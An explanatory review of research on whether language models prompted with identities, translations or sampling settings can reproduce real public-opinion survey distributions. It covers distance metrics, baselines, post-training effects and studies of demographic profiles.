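# Whether identity prompts, translation or sampling settings can make language models reproduce real public opinion

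## Opinion distributions and how a model's answers are compared with them

A public opinion survey asks a sample of people the same question and uses their answers to estimate how a whole population would reply. Since the early 2020s, researchers and pollsters have also put survey questions to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and asked the models to reply as members of some population would. Each reply represents an interview with one simulated respondent. A silicon sample is a set of such replies, generated from many different profiles and treated like survey data. The real answers to many survey questions are public, so anyone can check how closely a silicon sample matches them and whether a different prompt or setting brings it closer.

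The main appeal of simulating survey respondents with a language model is saving money. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes the hope that a few minutes of calls to a model could approximate a survey that takes months and thousands of dollars to field. It lists product teams, marketers and policy analysts among the users. According to *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), pollsters are also considering models for smaller jobs, either testing a questionnaire before fieldwork or filling in groups that have too few respondents in the sample.

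These jobs do not all need the same thing from the model. Someone choosing between draft questions may need only a rough ranking. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents ranked 22 candidate questions by average answer fairly well (a correlation of 0.71 with the human ranking), but they agreed with one another more than people do. Their answers may be good enough for choosing questions, but they are no use to a pollster who wants to know how divided the public is.

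### What a survey measures and what a model returns

Suppose a survey asks how strongly people agree that their city should ban cars from its centre, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Thirty per cent choose 1, 10 per cent choose 2, 20 per cent choose 3, 10 per cent choose 4 and 30 per cent choose 5. Those five shares are the population's opinion distribution on the question. The average answer is 3, the neutral point, though only 20 per cent of people choose it.

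Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, wrote this down for a large set of real questions. Their dataset, OpinionQA, holds 1,498 questions from the American Trends Panel of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. For a question $q$ the distribution is

$$D(q)=\sum_h w_h\,F(h,q)$$

where $F(h,q)$ records the option that person $h$ chose, and the weights $w_h$, which add up to one, correct for kinds of people whom the survey reached too often or too seldom. Summing over Democrats only, or over people aged 65 and above, gives the opinion distribution of that group.

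The human survey figures also contain sampling error. If the true share for option $k$ is $\theta_k$, the expected squared error of a random sample of $n$ people, summed over the options, is $V/n$, where $V=\sum_k\theta_k(1-\theta_k)$. Bang and colleagues give the example of a 60/40 split, where a sample of 100 people typically misses each share by about 4.9 percentage points and halving that error takes four times as many people. A small poll may therefore be too imprecise to distinguish a model that lands within a few points of it from one that matches public opinion exactly.

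A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model uses the text of the prompt to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. For a survey question, the researcher labels the options A to E and ends the prompt where a letter should come next, so one step of the cycle produces the whole answer.

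Researchers can also skip the draw and read the next-token probabilities directly, provided the developer makes them available. Santurkar and colleagues took the log probability $\ell_k$ of each option letter and rescaled:

$$\hat p_k=\frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.24, 0.08, 0.40, 0.04 and 0.04 to the letters A to E, and the remaining 0.20 to tokens that are not answer options, such as a line break. Dividing each letter's probability by their total, 0.80, gives a model distribution of 30, 10, 50, 5 and 5 per cent. Where the survey offered a refusal option, it was left out of this calculation and refusal rates were compared separately.

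There are other ways to get a distribution from a model. Most silicon samples come from running the model once for each profile and counting the answers. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared next-token probabilities with two further methods, having the model write a sequence of 30 answers and having it write a percentage for each option (a stated distribution). The methods often disagree for the same model and question, so a published score depends on the method as well as the model.

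Running the model more often does not repair a wrong distribution. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, split the expected squared error of an average over $M$ generated answers into two parts:

$$E(\bar H_M-\theta)^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{M}+(\mu-\theta)^2$$

Here $\theta$ is the true population value, $\mu$ is the long-run average of the model's answers, and $\sigma^2$ is their variance. Only the first part shrinks as $M$ grows. In one example, 45 per cent of the population agrees with a statement, while the model picks "agree" 50 per cent of the time. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval from 100 generated answers contains the true figure 81.4 per cent of the time. With 1,000 answers, this falls to 10.9 per cent, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

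### Base models and post-training

Developers build AI assistants in two stages. They first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large body of text written by many different people. When the base model is given a survey question, its probabilities reflect how text of that kind tends to continue. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes this stage as a combination of fine-tuning on curated example answers and methods that push the model towards answers people prefer, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

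Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out what the second kind of method does to the probabilities. In the idealised case, the trained model's probability for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model's probability, $r$ is the reward for the answer and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes. Take a starting model that divides evenly between two answers, one of which earns a reward one unit higher. At $\beta=1$ the split becomes 73 to 27. At $\beta=5$ it is 99.3 to 0.7. Nothing in the formula requires the losing answer to be bad. It only has to score slightly lower with whoever supplied the preferences.

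Developers want a model to converge on one answer when asked for the boiling point of water, but on a question that divides the public, this convergence removes the disagreement from the model's answers. *The One-Word Census* (2026) followed the open model OLMo 3.1 32B through its training stages on 96 short prompts. The share of its answers that matched the most common answer among 105 other models was 0.23 for the base model and 0.54 after fine-tuning on example answers. Part of this increase occurs because a base model first has to learn to answer at all instead of continuing the text in some other way.

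### The starting lean and the attempts to correct it

When a model isn't told whom to represent, its answers are closer to some populations' opinions than to others'. Among the 2022 models that Santurkar and colleagues tested, base models came closest to Americans with lower incomes and moderate views, while several models tuned on human feedback came closest to liberal, educated and well-off Americans. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar test across countries, in which five GPT models' answers expressed values similar to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Current models still match some populations better than others, even when the prompt describes the population. All sixteen models that Bang and colleagues tested in late 2026 predicted polls from the United States and Western Europe better than polls from elsewhere. These differences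 are not very surprising, because the people who write the training text, rate the answers and set the rules are not a random sample of any population.

Researchers have tried several ways to move the answers towards a chosen population:

- An identity prompt tells the model to answer as a person or group with given traits, for instance as a Republican woman of 68. Some studies use an identity-coded name instead, a personal name that suggests the group without stating it.
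- A country prompt asks for the answer that someone from a named country would give. A translated prompt puts the same question in another language and states no identity.
- Temperature is a setting that makes the draw among possible outputs more even when it is high and more concentrated when it is low.
- A request for a stated distribution drops the role-play and asks how a group would divide.
- Longer profiles add past answers or interview transcripts to the prompt. At the far end is the digital twin, a simulated respondent built from a long record of one real person's answers.

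### Measuring the distance between two distributions

Write $p_k$ for the share of people who chose option $k$, $q_k$ for the model's share, and $N$ for the number of options. The simplest measure is total variation distance:

$$TV(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^{N}|p_k-q_k|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap) and equals the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) uses it to show how far post-training can concentrate a model's answers. The paper asked models to pick a number from 1 to 30 and measured how far their answers were from an even spread over all thirty. For the small open model Gemma 3 4B, the distance rose from 0.135 in the base version to 0.966 in the post-trained one. The largest possible value is 0.967, so the post-trained model picked the same number almost every time.

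Total variation does not depend on the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues imagine a question to which every human answers "a great deal". One model puts all its probability on "a fair amount", the next option, and another puts all of it on "not at all", the last option. Both models are at a total variation distance of 1 from the humans, though the first model's answer is much closer to theirs.

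For this reason they used the Wasserstein distance, which others call the earth mover's distance. Picture the respondents standing in piles along the scale, and let it cost one unit to move the whole population one step. The distance is the lowest total cost of turning one set of piles into the other. On a scale with equal steps it equals the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares:

$$W(P,Q)=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\Big|\sum_{i\le k}p_i-\sum_{i\le k}q_i\Big|$$

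The largest possible value is $N-1$, when everyone has to travel from one end to the other. Dividing by that maximum, subtracting from one and averaging over a set of questions $Q$ gives the OpinionQA alignment score:

$$A=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

A score of 1 means a perfect match. With four options, the two imaginary models above score 0.67 and 0. The researcher must decide where to place an option such as "neither" on the scale. Santurkar and colleagues place such hedging answers at the average of the other options.

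A third family of measures comes from information theory. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $KL(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k p_k\log_2(p_k/q_k)$, becomes infinite as soon as the model gives no weight to an answer that somebody chose, which happens constantly with post-trained models. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their midpoint $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$JS(P,Q)=\tfrac12 KL(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 KL(Q\,\|\,M)$$

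The Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to 1 when computed with base-2 logarithms. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Some papers report the divergence and others the distance, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Like total variation, both measures ignore any order among the answer options.

Entropy does a different job. It describes the spread of a single distribution and makes no comparison:

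$$H(P)=-\sum_{k=1}^{N}p_k\log_2 p_k$$

Dividing the entropy of an answer distribution by $\log_2 N$, where $N$ is the number of options, gives normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the options draw equal shares. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used it to sort survey and experiment questions by how much people disagree on them, then compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. On questions where people largely agreed, post-training improved the predictions by up to 40 points on a 100-point scale. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and reached zero at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, above which post-training made the predictions worse.

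Entropy also ignores the order of the answers. A population split evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" has an entropy of one bit, and so does one split evenly between "agree" and "strongly agree". *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses entropy for unordered options and a measure called dissention for ordered scales. Dissention also counts how far each answer lies from the average. On a five-point scale, the first population scores 1, the maximum, and the second scores about 0.19.

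The measures can give conflicting results, as the car-ban question shows. The table compares the human distribution (30, 10, 20, 10 and 30 per cent) with those of three very crude models.

| Distribution | Mean | Total variation | Wasserstein | OpinionQA score | Jensen-Shannon distance | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Model always picks 3 | 3 | 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0 |
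| Model gives each option 20% | 3 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Model always picks 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 |

The model that always picks the middle matches the human average exactly, so a report that gave only means would show no error. But to match the human distribution, 80 per cent of its simulated respondents would have to change their answer. Sixty per cent would have to move two steps, to the ends of the scale, and 20 per cent would have to move one step, to 2 or 4. The average move across all simulated respondents is 1.4 scale points.

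The other rows show the limits of the measures themselves. Always picking 1 scores better than always picking 3 by total variation and Jensen-Shannon distance, because more people chose 1. The order reverses by Wasserstein distance, because the middle option is closer to people's answers on average. A model that has missed the whole dispute can still get an OpinionQA score of 0.65, which sounds respectable. Scores on that scale are close together, so small differences can matter. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), which still uses the scale, reports that a model's tilt towards left-leaning respondents was 0.073 after fine-tuning on left-coded economic material and 0.008 after fine-tuning on right-coded material.

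A real model can come close to giving the same answer every time, as the always-neutral model does. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by writing the target distribution into the prompt and asking for one draw at a time. For each of five structured targets, at least 98 per cent of 200 calls produced the same answer. One of those targets was a 50/50 split between the two ends of a scale.

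### What a method has to beat

A distance means little without a baseline to compare it with. One simple baseline is uniform guessing, which gives every option an equal share. Another puts all the weight on the most common human answer, as a model would if it always named the most popular view correctly. Meister and colleagues computed both, averaging over OpinionQA, its cross-national counterpart GlobalOpinionQA and a set of book ratings. Uniform guessing had a total variation distance of 0.363 from the human answers, and the correct top answer had about 0.71, almost twice as far. The best of their five models, all from 2024 or earlier, reached 0.226 with stated distributions. They also calculated a floor for the method in which a model writes 30 answers in a row, since even 30 draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

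Hu and colleagues built the uniform baseline into their score:

$$S=100\left(1-\frac{TV(P,Q)}{TV(P,U)}\right)$$

where $U$ is the uniform distribution. Guessing evenly earns 0 and a perfect match earns 100. (In practice they divide by the average distance across a whole dataset, since a question on which people split evenly would otherwise put a zero under the line.) The best of their 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 in 2025, and ten models scored below zero. A researcher using any of those ten would have done better to leave the model out and write down equal shares.

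The yardstick that matters most for identity prompts is a different one: take the result for the whole population and give it to every group unchanged. If a prompt such as "answer as a Hispanic man" cannot beat that, it has added nothing about Hispanic men. Bang and colleagues ran this test on current models and expressed the results in real people. They call a source of predictions worth $r$ respondents if

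$$r=\frac{V}{G}$$

where $G$ is the source's average squared error and $V$, as before, is the expected squared error of asking one random person. For the car-ban question $V$ is 0.76 and the always-neutral model has a squared error of 0.84, so it is worth 0.9 of a respondent. Stopping one stranger in the street would on average serve slightly better. (A single question is too little to judge a model by, and they average over hundreds.)

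On 961 questions from older surveys, giving each answer option an equal share was as accurate as a sample of 4 respondents. Using another population's real answers to the same question was as accurate as a sample of 10, and the best model was as accurate as a sample of 23. For twenty demographic and political groups in US polls from the autumn of 2026, using the overall result as the estimate for every group was as accurate as polling 15 members of the group. Eleven GPT and Claude models, prompted for each group without any real results, ranged from 6 to 27. For broad groups such as men and women, whose answers stay close to the national figure, the overall result was as accurate as polling 179 members, compared with 34 for the best model.

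Predicting individuals' answers needs its own baselines. Chen and colleagues use the most common answer to the question and a lookup table that returns the usual answer of real people with the same age, sex, education and so on. The lookup table is harder to beat, and a simulated respondent that does not beat it adds nothing to what the demographic labels already provide.

### Spread within groups and differences between them

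All the measures so far can look good for a whole population while the groups inside it are wrong. The tool for seeing this is a standard identity, which Hou and Wang apply to generated answers. With $Y$ for the answer and $X$ for the group a person belongs to,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]}_{\text{within groups}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y\mid X]\big)}_{\text{between groups}}$$

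The first part is how much members of the same group differ from one another (within-group spread). The second part grows with the distance between the groups' averages (between-group difference).

Suppose two groups of equal size, such as city and country dwellers, are scored on an attitude from 1 to 5. Each score averages several questions, so it can be a fraction. Among real people, the group means are 2.5 and 3.5, and the variance within each group is 1.5. Each mean is 0.5 from the overall mean of 3, so the between-group variance is 0.5² = 0.25 and the total variance is 1.75. A model produces group means of 1.7 and 4.3, with a variance of 0.06 within each group. Its between-group variance is 1.3² = 1.69, so its total variance is also 1.75.

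The model matches the overall mean and variance but gets the two groups wrong. The real groups overlap heavily. Their averages are one point apart and the typical deviation inside each is about 1.2 points, so many city dwellers score above the average country dweller. In the model's version, the averages are 2.6 points apart and the typical deviation is a quarter of a point, so no simulated city dweller scores close to the simulated country dwellers. The model has flattened both groups, meaning that it gives them less within-group spread than their real members show. It has also moved their averages far enough apart to make up for the lost spread, which is why the overall variance still matches.

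Dividing the between-group part by the total gives the share of variation that group membership explains, which statisticians write as $\eta^2$ (eta squared). It is 0.14 for the people in this invented example and 0.97 for the model. Chen and colleagues subtract the human value from the model's and use the difference as an index of stereotyping. In real data from the US General Social Survey, political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60 to 69 per cent in the answers of the models Chen and colleagues tested.

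Errors can also cancel in the opposite direction. In another of Hou and Wang's examples, 30 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of an equally large one agree with a statement, and the model gives 50 per cent for both. The national figure is right, but the model's answers don't show the 40-point gap between the groups.

The wrong mix of profiles can hide a model's errors. With the same two human groups, suppose the silicon sample draws 70 per cent of its profiles from the first group instead of half, and the model overstates agreement by ten points in each. The sample then shows 52 per cent agreement, close to the true 50. Correcting the mix to half and half raises the estimate to 60, because the skewed mix had offset eight points of the model's ten-point error.

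## Telling the model who to answer as

An identity prompt puts a description of a person or group before a survey question and leaves the question unchanged, so any systematic difference in the model's answers comes from the description. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether such descriptions bring the answers closer to what the described people think. Some report near-perfect matches and others report no benefit. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which questions they asked and how they scored the answers.

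### How an identity prompt is built

Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of stating the same trait in a prompt. The QA form opens the prompt with an earlier survey question, such as one about party affiliation, in Pew's own wording and with "Democrat" filled in as the answer. The BIO form gives the same information in free text, like a respondent's short autobiography. The PORTRAY form instructs the model to pretend to be a Democrat.

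These forms carry the same information, but a model can respond to them differently. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) lists the role instruction's format among the things that change simulated answers. Fröhling and colleagues reviewed studies that compare formats and found few consistent results. They cite one comparison from 2024 in which stating a person's traits outright worked better than giving an identity-coded name from which the model had to infer them.

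Santurkar and colleagues described one trait at a time. Most later work combines several into a profile, such as a Catholic woman of 52 with a college degree, an office job and a middling income. The researcher can also choose between describing a whole group once, and reading its opinion distribution from the next-token probabilities, and writing a separate profile for each of a thousand or more simulated respondents. With separate profiles, the share of the silicon sample that picks option $k$ is, on average,

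$$\hat p_k=\sum_x s(x)\,m_k(x)$$

where $s(x)$ is the share of the population with profile $x$ and $m_k(x)$ is the probability that the model picks option $k$ when the prompt contains that profile. Census tables or an existing survey can supply $s(x)$. Only $m_k(x)$ comes from the model.

Under the formula, answers in a silicon sample can disagree because different profiles lead to different answers or because the same profile leads to different answers on different runs. Post-trained models often repeat one answer run after run, so in practice most of the disagreement has to come from differences between profiles.

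### Early results on voting

There is a fairly simple reason to expect identity prompts to work. A model's answer depends on everything in the prompt. People who write that they go to church every week, or that they rent a flat in a big city, also write about politics, and some opinions turn up more often in their texts than in other people's. If the model has learned these associations, a description of such a person should raise the probability of the answers that such people tend to give. (The training text also contains what outsiders write about them, and nothing guarantees that the model draws on the right part.)

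Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, built a research method on this idea. They argued that a language model has many leans rather than one, each tied to particular demographic traits. The right description, they thought, could select among those in GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. They looked for "algorithmic fidelity", meaning that the links between traits, attitudes and circumstances in the model match those in real human groups. They created a "silicon sample", a term the paper introduced, by simulating one participant with the same traits as each real participant in the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of US voters. The simulated answers correlated with the real ones at above 0.90.

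The method needs the traits of real individuals, which a pollster doesn't have before running a survey. Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Random Silicon Sampling*, therefore drew the profiles at random. They calculated how common each value of eight traits was among the 5,441 respondents to the 2020 ANES: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance and whether the person discusses politics. They then drew a value for each trait, wrote the profile in the first person and asked GPT-3.5 how this person would vote.

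Among the real respondents, about 59 per cent chose Joe Biden and 41 per cent Donald Trump. In ten random samples, Biden's share ranged from 56.6 to 58.0 per cent, and in nine of them the difference from the real result was not statistically significant. A silicon sample with the real respondents' profiles was slightly further off, at 55.6 per cent.

That last comparison is a reason to doubt the test. Sun and colleagues drew each trait separately, so some of their profiles combine traits that rarely occur together, such as Republican loyalties and very liberal views. If a sample containing such profiles comes closer to the truth than a sample of realistic ones, a correct total is weak evidence that the simulated individuals are right.

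The 2020 vote is also one of the easiest questions to predict. Party and ideology were among the eight traits, and in a two-candidate race they nearly determine a person's vote. The result had been public for well over a year when OpenAI released GPT-3.5, so the model could have learned the total from its training text.

Results were much worse on other subjects. Sun and colleagues asked the model ten more questions, on topics such as gender roles, climate change and refugees, and compared the answers for 23 subgroups. For the vote, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between simulated and real answers averaged 0.0004. For the other topics, the subgroup averages ran from 0.25 for White respondents to 0.63 for Black respondents. For scale, simulating an even split as 80 to 20 gives a divergence of about 0.2. Party membership no longer helped much either, since Democrats (0.55) and independents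 (0.58) were among the groups the model reproduced worst. The model did do well on some topics, such as income inequality, where the divergence for White respondents was zero to four decimal places.

Santurkar and colleagues had already tested identity prompts on a wide range of opinions in 2023. They took 500 highly contentious questions from OpinionQA and 22 groups, among them Republicans, Asian Americans and Jews. For every question and group they tried the QA, BIO and PORTRAY forms and kept whichever came closest to the group's real answers:

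$$S=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\max_{c}\,A_c(q)$$

Here $A_c(q)$ is the OpinionQA alignment score for question $q$ with prompt form $c$. This procedure favors identity prompts because the model had three attempts at each question with a description and only one without. The best of three attempts will usually score higher than a single one, even if the description gives the model no useful information. The procedure also can't be used for a new question, because choosing the best form requires the human answers.

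Describing a group in the prompt brought eight of the nine models closer to that group's opinions, but only modestly. The match improved by a similar factor for most groups, so the groups that a model had matched badly without a description were still matched worse than others with one. This gap between groups remained in every model and was smallest in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022.

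### How much a profile can predict

Even a perfect model could not reliably predict a person's answers from a demographic profile alone, because people with the same traits disagree. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured this limit on annotations, the labels people give to texts, such as ratings of how offensive a comment is. In most of their datasets, a linear regression on people's traits explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in their labels.

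They then gave the same traits to language models as identity prompts. The more strongly the traits correlated with the labels, the more accurate the prompted models were. A model with 70 billion parameters captured 81 per cent of the variance that the regression could explain, without having seen any of the labels. The model made impressive use of the available information, but if the traits explain only 10 per cent of the variance, the model captures about 8 per cent.

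Survey answers have the same problem. Fröhling and colleagues cite a measurement of how often people with identical basic demographics share opinions. The scores clustered around 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

It would be a mistake to conclude that demographics don't matter. Take two groups of equal size. In one, 40 per cent agree with a statement, and in the other 60 per cent do. Each group lies 0.1 from the overall share of 0.5, so the between-group variance is 0.01. The total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and group membership explains 4 per cent of it. For two equal groups on either side of an even split, the general rule is

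$$\eta^2=d^2$$

where $d$ is the gap between the groups' shares. Someone who knows only a person's group can guess the answer correctly 60 per cent of the time, hardly better than a coin. But a 20-point gap between two groups is a major finding in an opinion poll. Hu and Collier's limit therefore excuses a model for getting individuals wrong. It does not excuse a model for missing a difference between groups that the survey plainly shows.

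### Individuals, populations and groups

Studies score identity prompts in different ways, and an invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a city asks its residents whether it should cap rents. Half are tenants, of whom 80 per cent say yes, and half are homeowners, of whom 40 per cent say yes, so 60 per cent say yes overall. The table gives scores for three silicon samples. "Individuals matched" is the share of simulated respondents who give the same answer as the real person they stand for. The other columns give total variation distance, first for the whole city and then averaged over tenants and homeowners.

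| Simulated answers | Individuals matched | Distance for the whole city | Average distance for the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says yes | 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 60% say yes, picked at random | 52% | 0 | 0.20 |
| All tenants say yes, all homeowners say no | 70% | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Picking 60 per cent at random reproduces the city's overall opinion perfectly but matches individuals worst of the three. Splitting the city by tenure matches individuals best, but it estimates opinion among tenants and among homeowners less accurately than the random sample, which gives both groups the citywide figure. A researcher who replaced the first sample with the second could truthfully report either that profiles made the match to individuals worse or that they removed all the error in the citywide figure.

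Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested whether models given a real person's profile would answer survey questions as that person did. They used 31 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey, an international survey of social attitudes. Each profile gave one respondent's gender, age, education, employment status, occupation, income, religion and ethnic group, but not party or ideology. They compared the models' answers with answers to the same prompt without the profile, and with uniform random guessing.

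The guesses matched the real respondent 27.3 per cent of the time. Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, reached 37.0 per cent without the profile and 36.6 per cent with it. Qwen3 4B, a small open model from 2025, reached 39.1 per cent without the profile and 39.8 per cent with it. On a second score, which gave partial credit for near misses on ordered scales, Llama fell from 0.621 to 0.612 with the profile and Qwen stayed at 0.627. None of the differences between the two prompts was statistically significant.

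Taday Morocho and colleagues overstate their findings when they write in their abstract that profiles significantly degrade performance in many cases. Only a handful of subgroups show a significant change, and some of these are tiny. In one, made up of four farm owners, the profile improved Qwen's answers. The profile made very little difference on most questions but a large difference on a few, including one about confidence in the United Nations, where both models gained exact matches. Accuracy also still differed between groups. With profiles, Qwen matched 40.7 per cent of White respondents' answers and 36.8 per cent of Black respondents'.

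Both models are small and the older one is badly dated, so the result may understate what a current model can do with a profile. But a demographic profile can improve individual matching less than any other score, because people with the same traits disagree so much.

The most favourable recent result is for whole populations. Fröhling and colleagues found that giving models profiles of survey participants brought the distribution of answers closer to the real one, with every method they tried for choosing the traits in the profiles. They tested six open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters on the US and German general social surveys and on the World Values Survey in both countries. From each survey they used the ten questions on which people agreed most and the ten on which they disagreed most. They asked each question with one profile per participant, and equally often without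 a profile, then measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's answers and the real distribution.

Their profiles contain more than demographics. Each consists of five items from the whole questionnaire, which had between 207 and 582 variables, many about attitudes and behaviour, so a profile for one political question could include the participant's answer to another. The comparison is also easy to beat on a divided question. A model that gives the same default answer three thousand times will be far from an evenly split population, and almost anything that varies its answers will reduce the distance.

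In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested whether the improvement comes from the traits themselves or whether any source of variety would produce it. They used 1,000 respondents from a Pew survey on economic inequality and 1,513 US respondents from an international survey on national identity. For each respondent, they gave the model that person's own 15-field demographic record, the record of a randomly chosen respondent, or no record.

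When the model had no other information about the respondent, adding either the respondent's own profile or a stranger's improved the population estimates by 8 to 10 percentage points of total variation distance. This fits the early finding that random silicon samples can match a vote total. A better population estimate is therefore poor evidence that the model's answers reflect the individual respondent.

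Models need the right profiles to reproduce differences between groups. Wang and colleagues looked at every pair of groups whose real answers differed by at least five points and by more than sampling error could explain. When given the respondents' own records and no other information, the models reproduced 40 per cent of these differences in the Pew survey and 34 per cent in the international one. When given strangers' records, they reproduced about 1 per cent. So the models do use the traits in the records, but they miss most of the differences even when the traits are correct.

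A model that reproduces some group differences can still be less accurate than one that shows none, as when the sample in the rent example splits tenants from homeowners too sharply. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, found this with three leading models on ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada, covering health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. The prompts described groups by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. The models' answers for these groups were less accurate than the survey's average answer applied to every group.

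The errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models understated the differences between groups on some topics and overstated them on others, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so a second model is not a reliable check on the first.

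Ratto's baseline is demanding because it uses the survey's real average, which is available only after the survey has been run. The result means that an identity prompt is a poor way to break an existing poll down by group, but it doesn't settle whether the prompts are useful where no poll exists. The best of the models that Bang and colleagues compared with the same kind of baseline did beat it, though their groups included political ones, while Ratto's were purely demographic.

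### Which questions and which traits

How well identity prompts work depends partly on how much people disagree about a question. With profiles, Fröhling and colleagues' models came closer to the real distribution of answers on divided questions than on questions where most people agreed. Without profiles, the models did better on the questions where most people agreed. The researchers expected this. A model's default answer tends to be the majority's, which is nearly right when almost everyone agrees, so a profile can only move some simulated respondents away from it. On a divided question, the default answer is wrong for a large part of the population, so a profile can help by making the model answer differently for different people.

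Hu and Collier's results only partly agree with those of Fröhling and colleagues. Hu and Collier found that profiles helped most on texts where annotators disagreed often but only slightly. The ordered questions that Fröhling and colleagues count as most divided are those where people choose answers at opposite ends of the scale. Because the two studies use different tasks and scores, and Fröhling and colleagues tested only the extremes of disagreement, it is unclear how profiles perform on the many questions with moderate disagreement.

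How well the models reproduced group differences also depended on the subject of the question. Wang and colleagues sorted the Pew questions into those about people's own circumstances, such as debts and savings, and those about attitudes, such as what the government should do about inequality. For this comparison, they also gave the models eight of each respondent's earlier answers. The median model reproduced 76 per cent of the group differences in circumstances and 22 per cent of those in attitudes.

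Circumstances, such as whether someone owns investments, are easier for models to predict. People with household incomes of $100,000 or more are 45 points more likely than people with $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. When the prompt stated these two incomes, the median model's answers differed by 51 points. This gap is easy to predict without knowing much about the people, because those with high incomes have more money to invest.

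Attitudes follow less directly from a label. In the real survey, the share who thought reducing economic inequality should not be a priority for the federal government was 20 points lower among Black respondents than among White ones. Seven of eleven open models put the two groups within five points of each other. The profiles and earlier answers contained enough information to do better. Wang and colleagues gave the same information to a statistical model fitted to other respondents' answers, and it reproduced 77 per cent of the differences in attitudes, though it had the advantage of learning from real answers to the question it was predicting. Larger language models did better than smaller ones, but the best tested, including commercial ones, reproduced only about 60 per cent of all the differences in the Pew survey, compared with 82 per cent for the statistical model.

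Ratto's findings complicate this division because, in the US and Canadian surveys, models erased group differences in reports of access to services and other lived experience, which are circumstances too. This is probably because some circumstances follow from a trait in the profile, as owning shares follows from income, while others depend on where people live and how institutions treat them. A short profile doesn't show, for example, whether someone has managed to see a doctor. In Pew's own test, by contrast, synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic subgroups (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

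The choice of traits in the profile also matters, and adding more does not always help. Fröhling and colleagues cite experiments on tasks with correct answers in which irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points. Wang and colleagues tested synthetic profiles with four fields and longer ones with nine, which added details such as exact age, occupation and city. The population estimates were worse with the longer profiles than with no profile.

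Fröhling and colleagues compared six methods of picking five items for each question. The best results came from picking the items that correlated most strongly with the answers in real survey data, or those most useful to a standard machine-learning model for predicting those answers. Asking the language model to pick the most relevant items worked less well, and its choices were unstable. Even the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, named the same item as the most important in only 58 per cent of repeated runs.

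This advice is useful, but computing the correlations requires people's real answers to the target question, or at least to a similar one. A pollster who repeats a question every year has those answers, while someone with an entirely new question has to rely on judgement or on the model's own choice.

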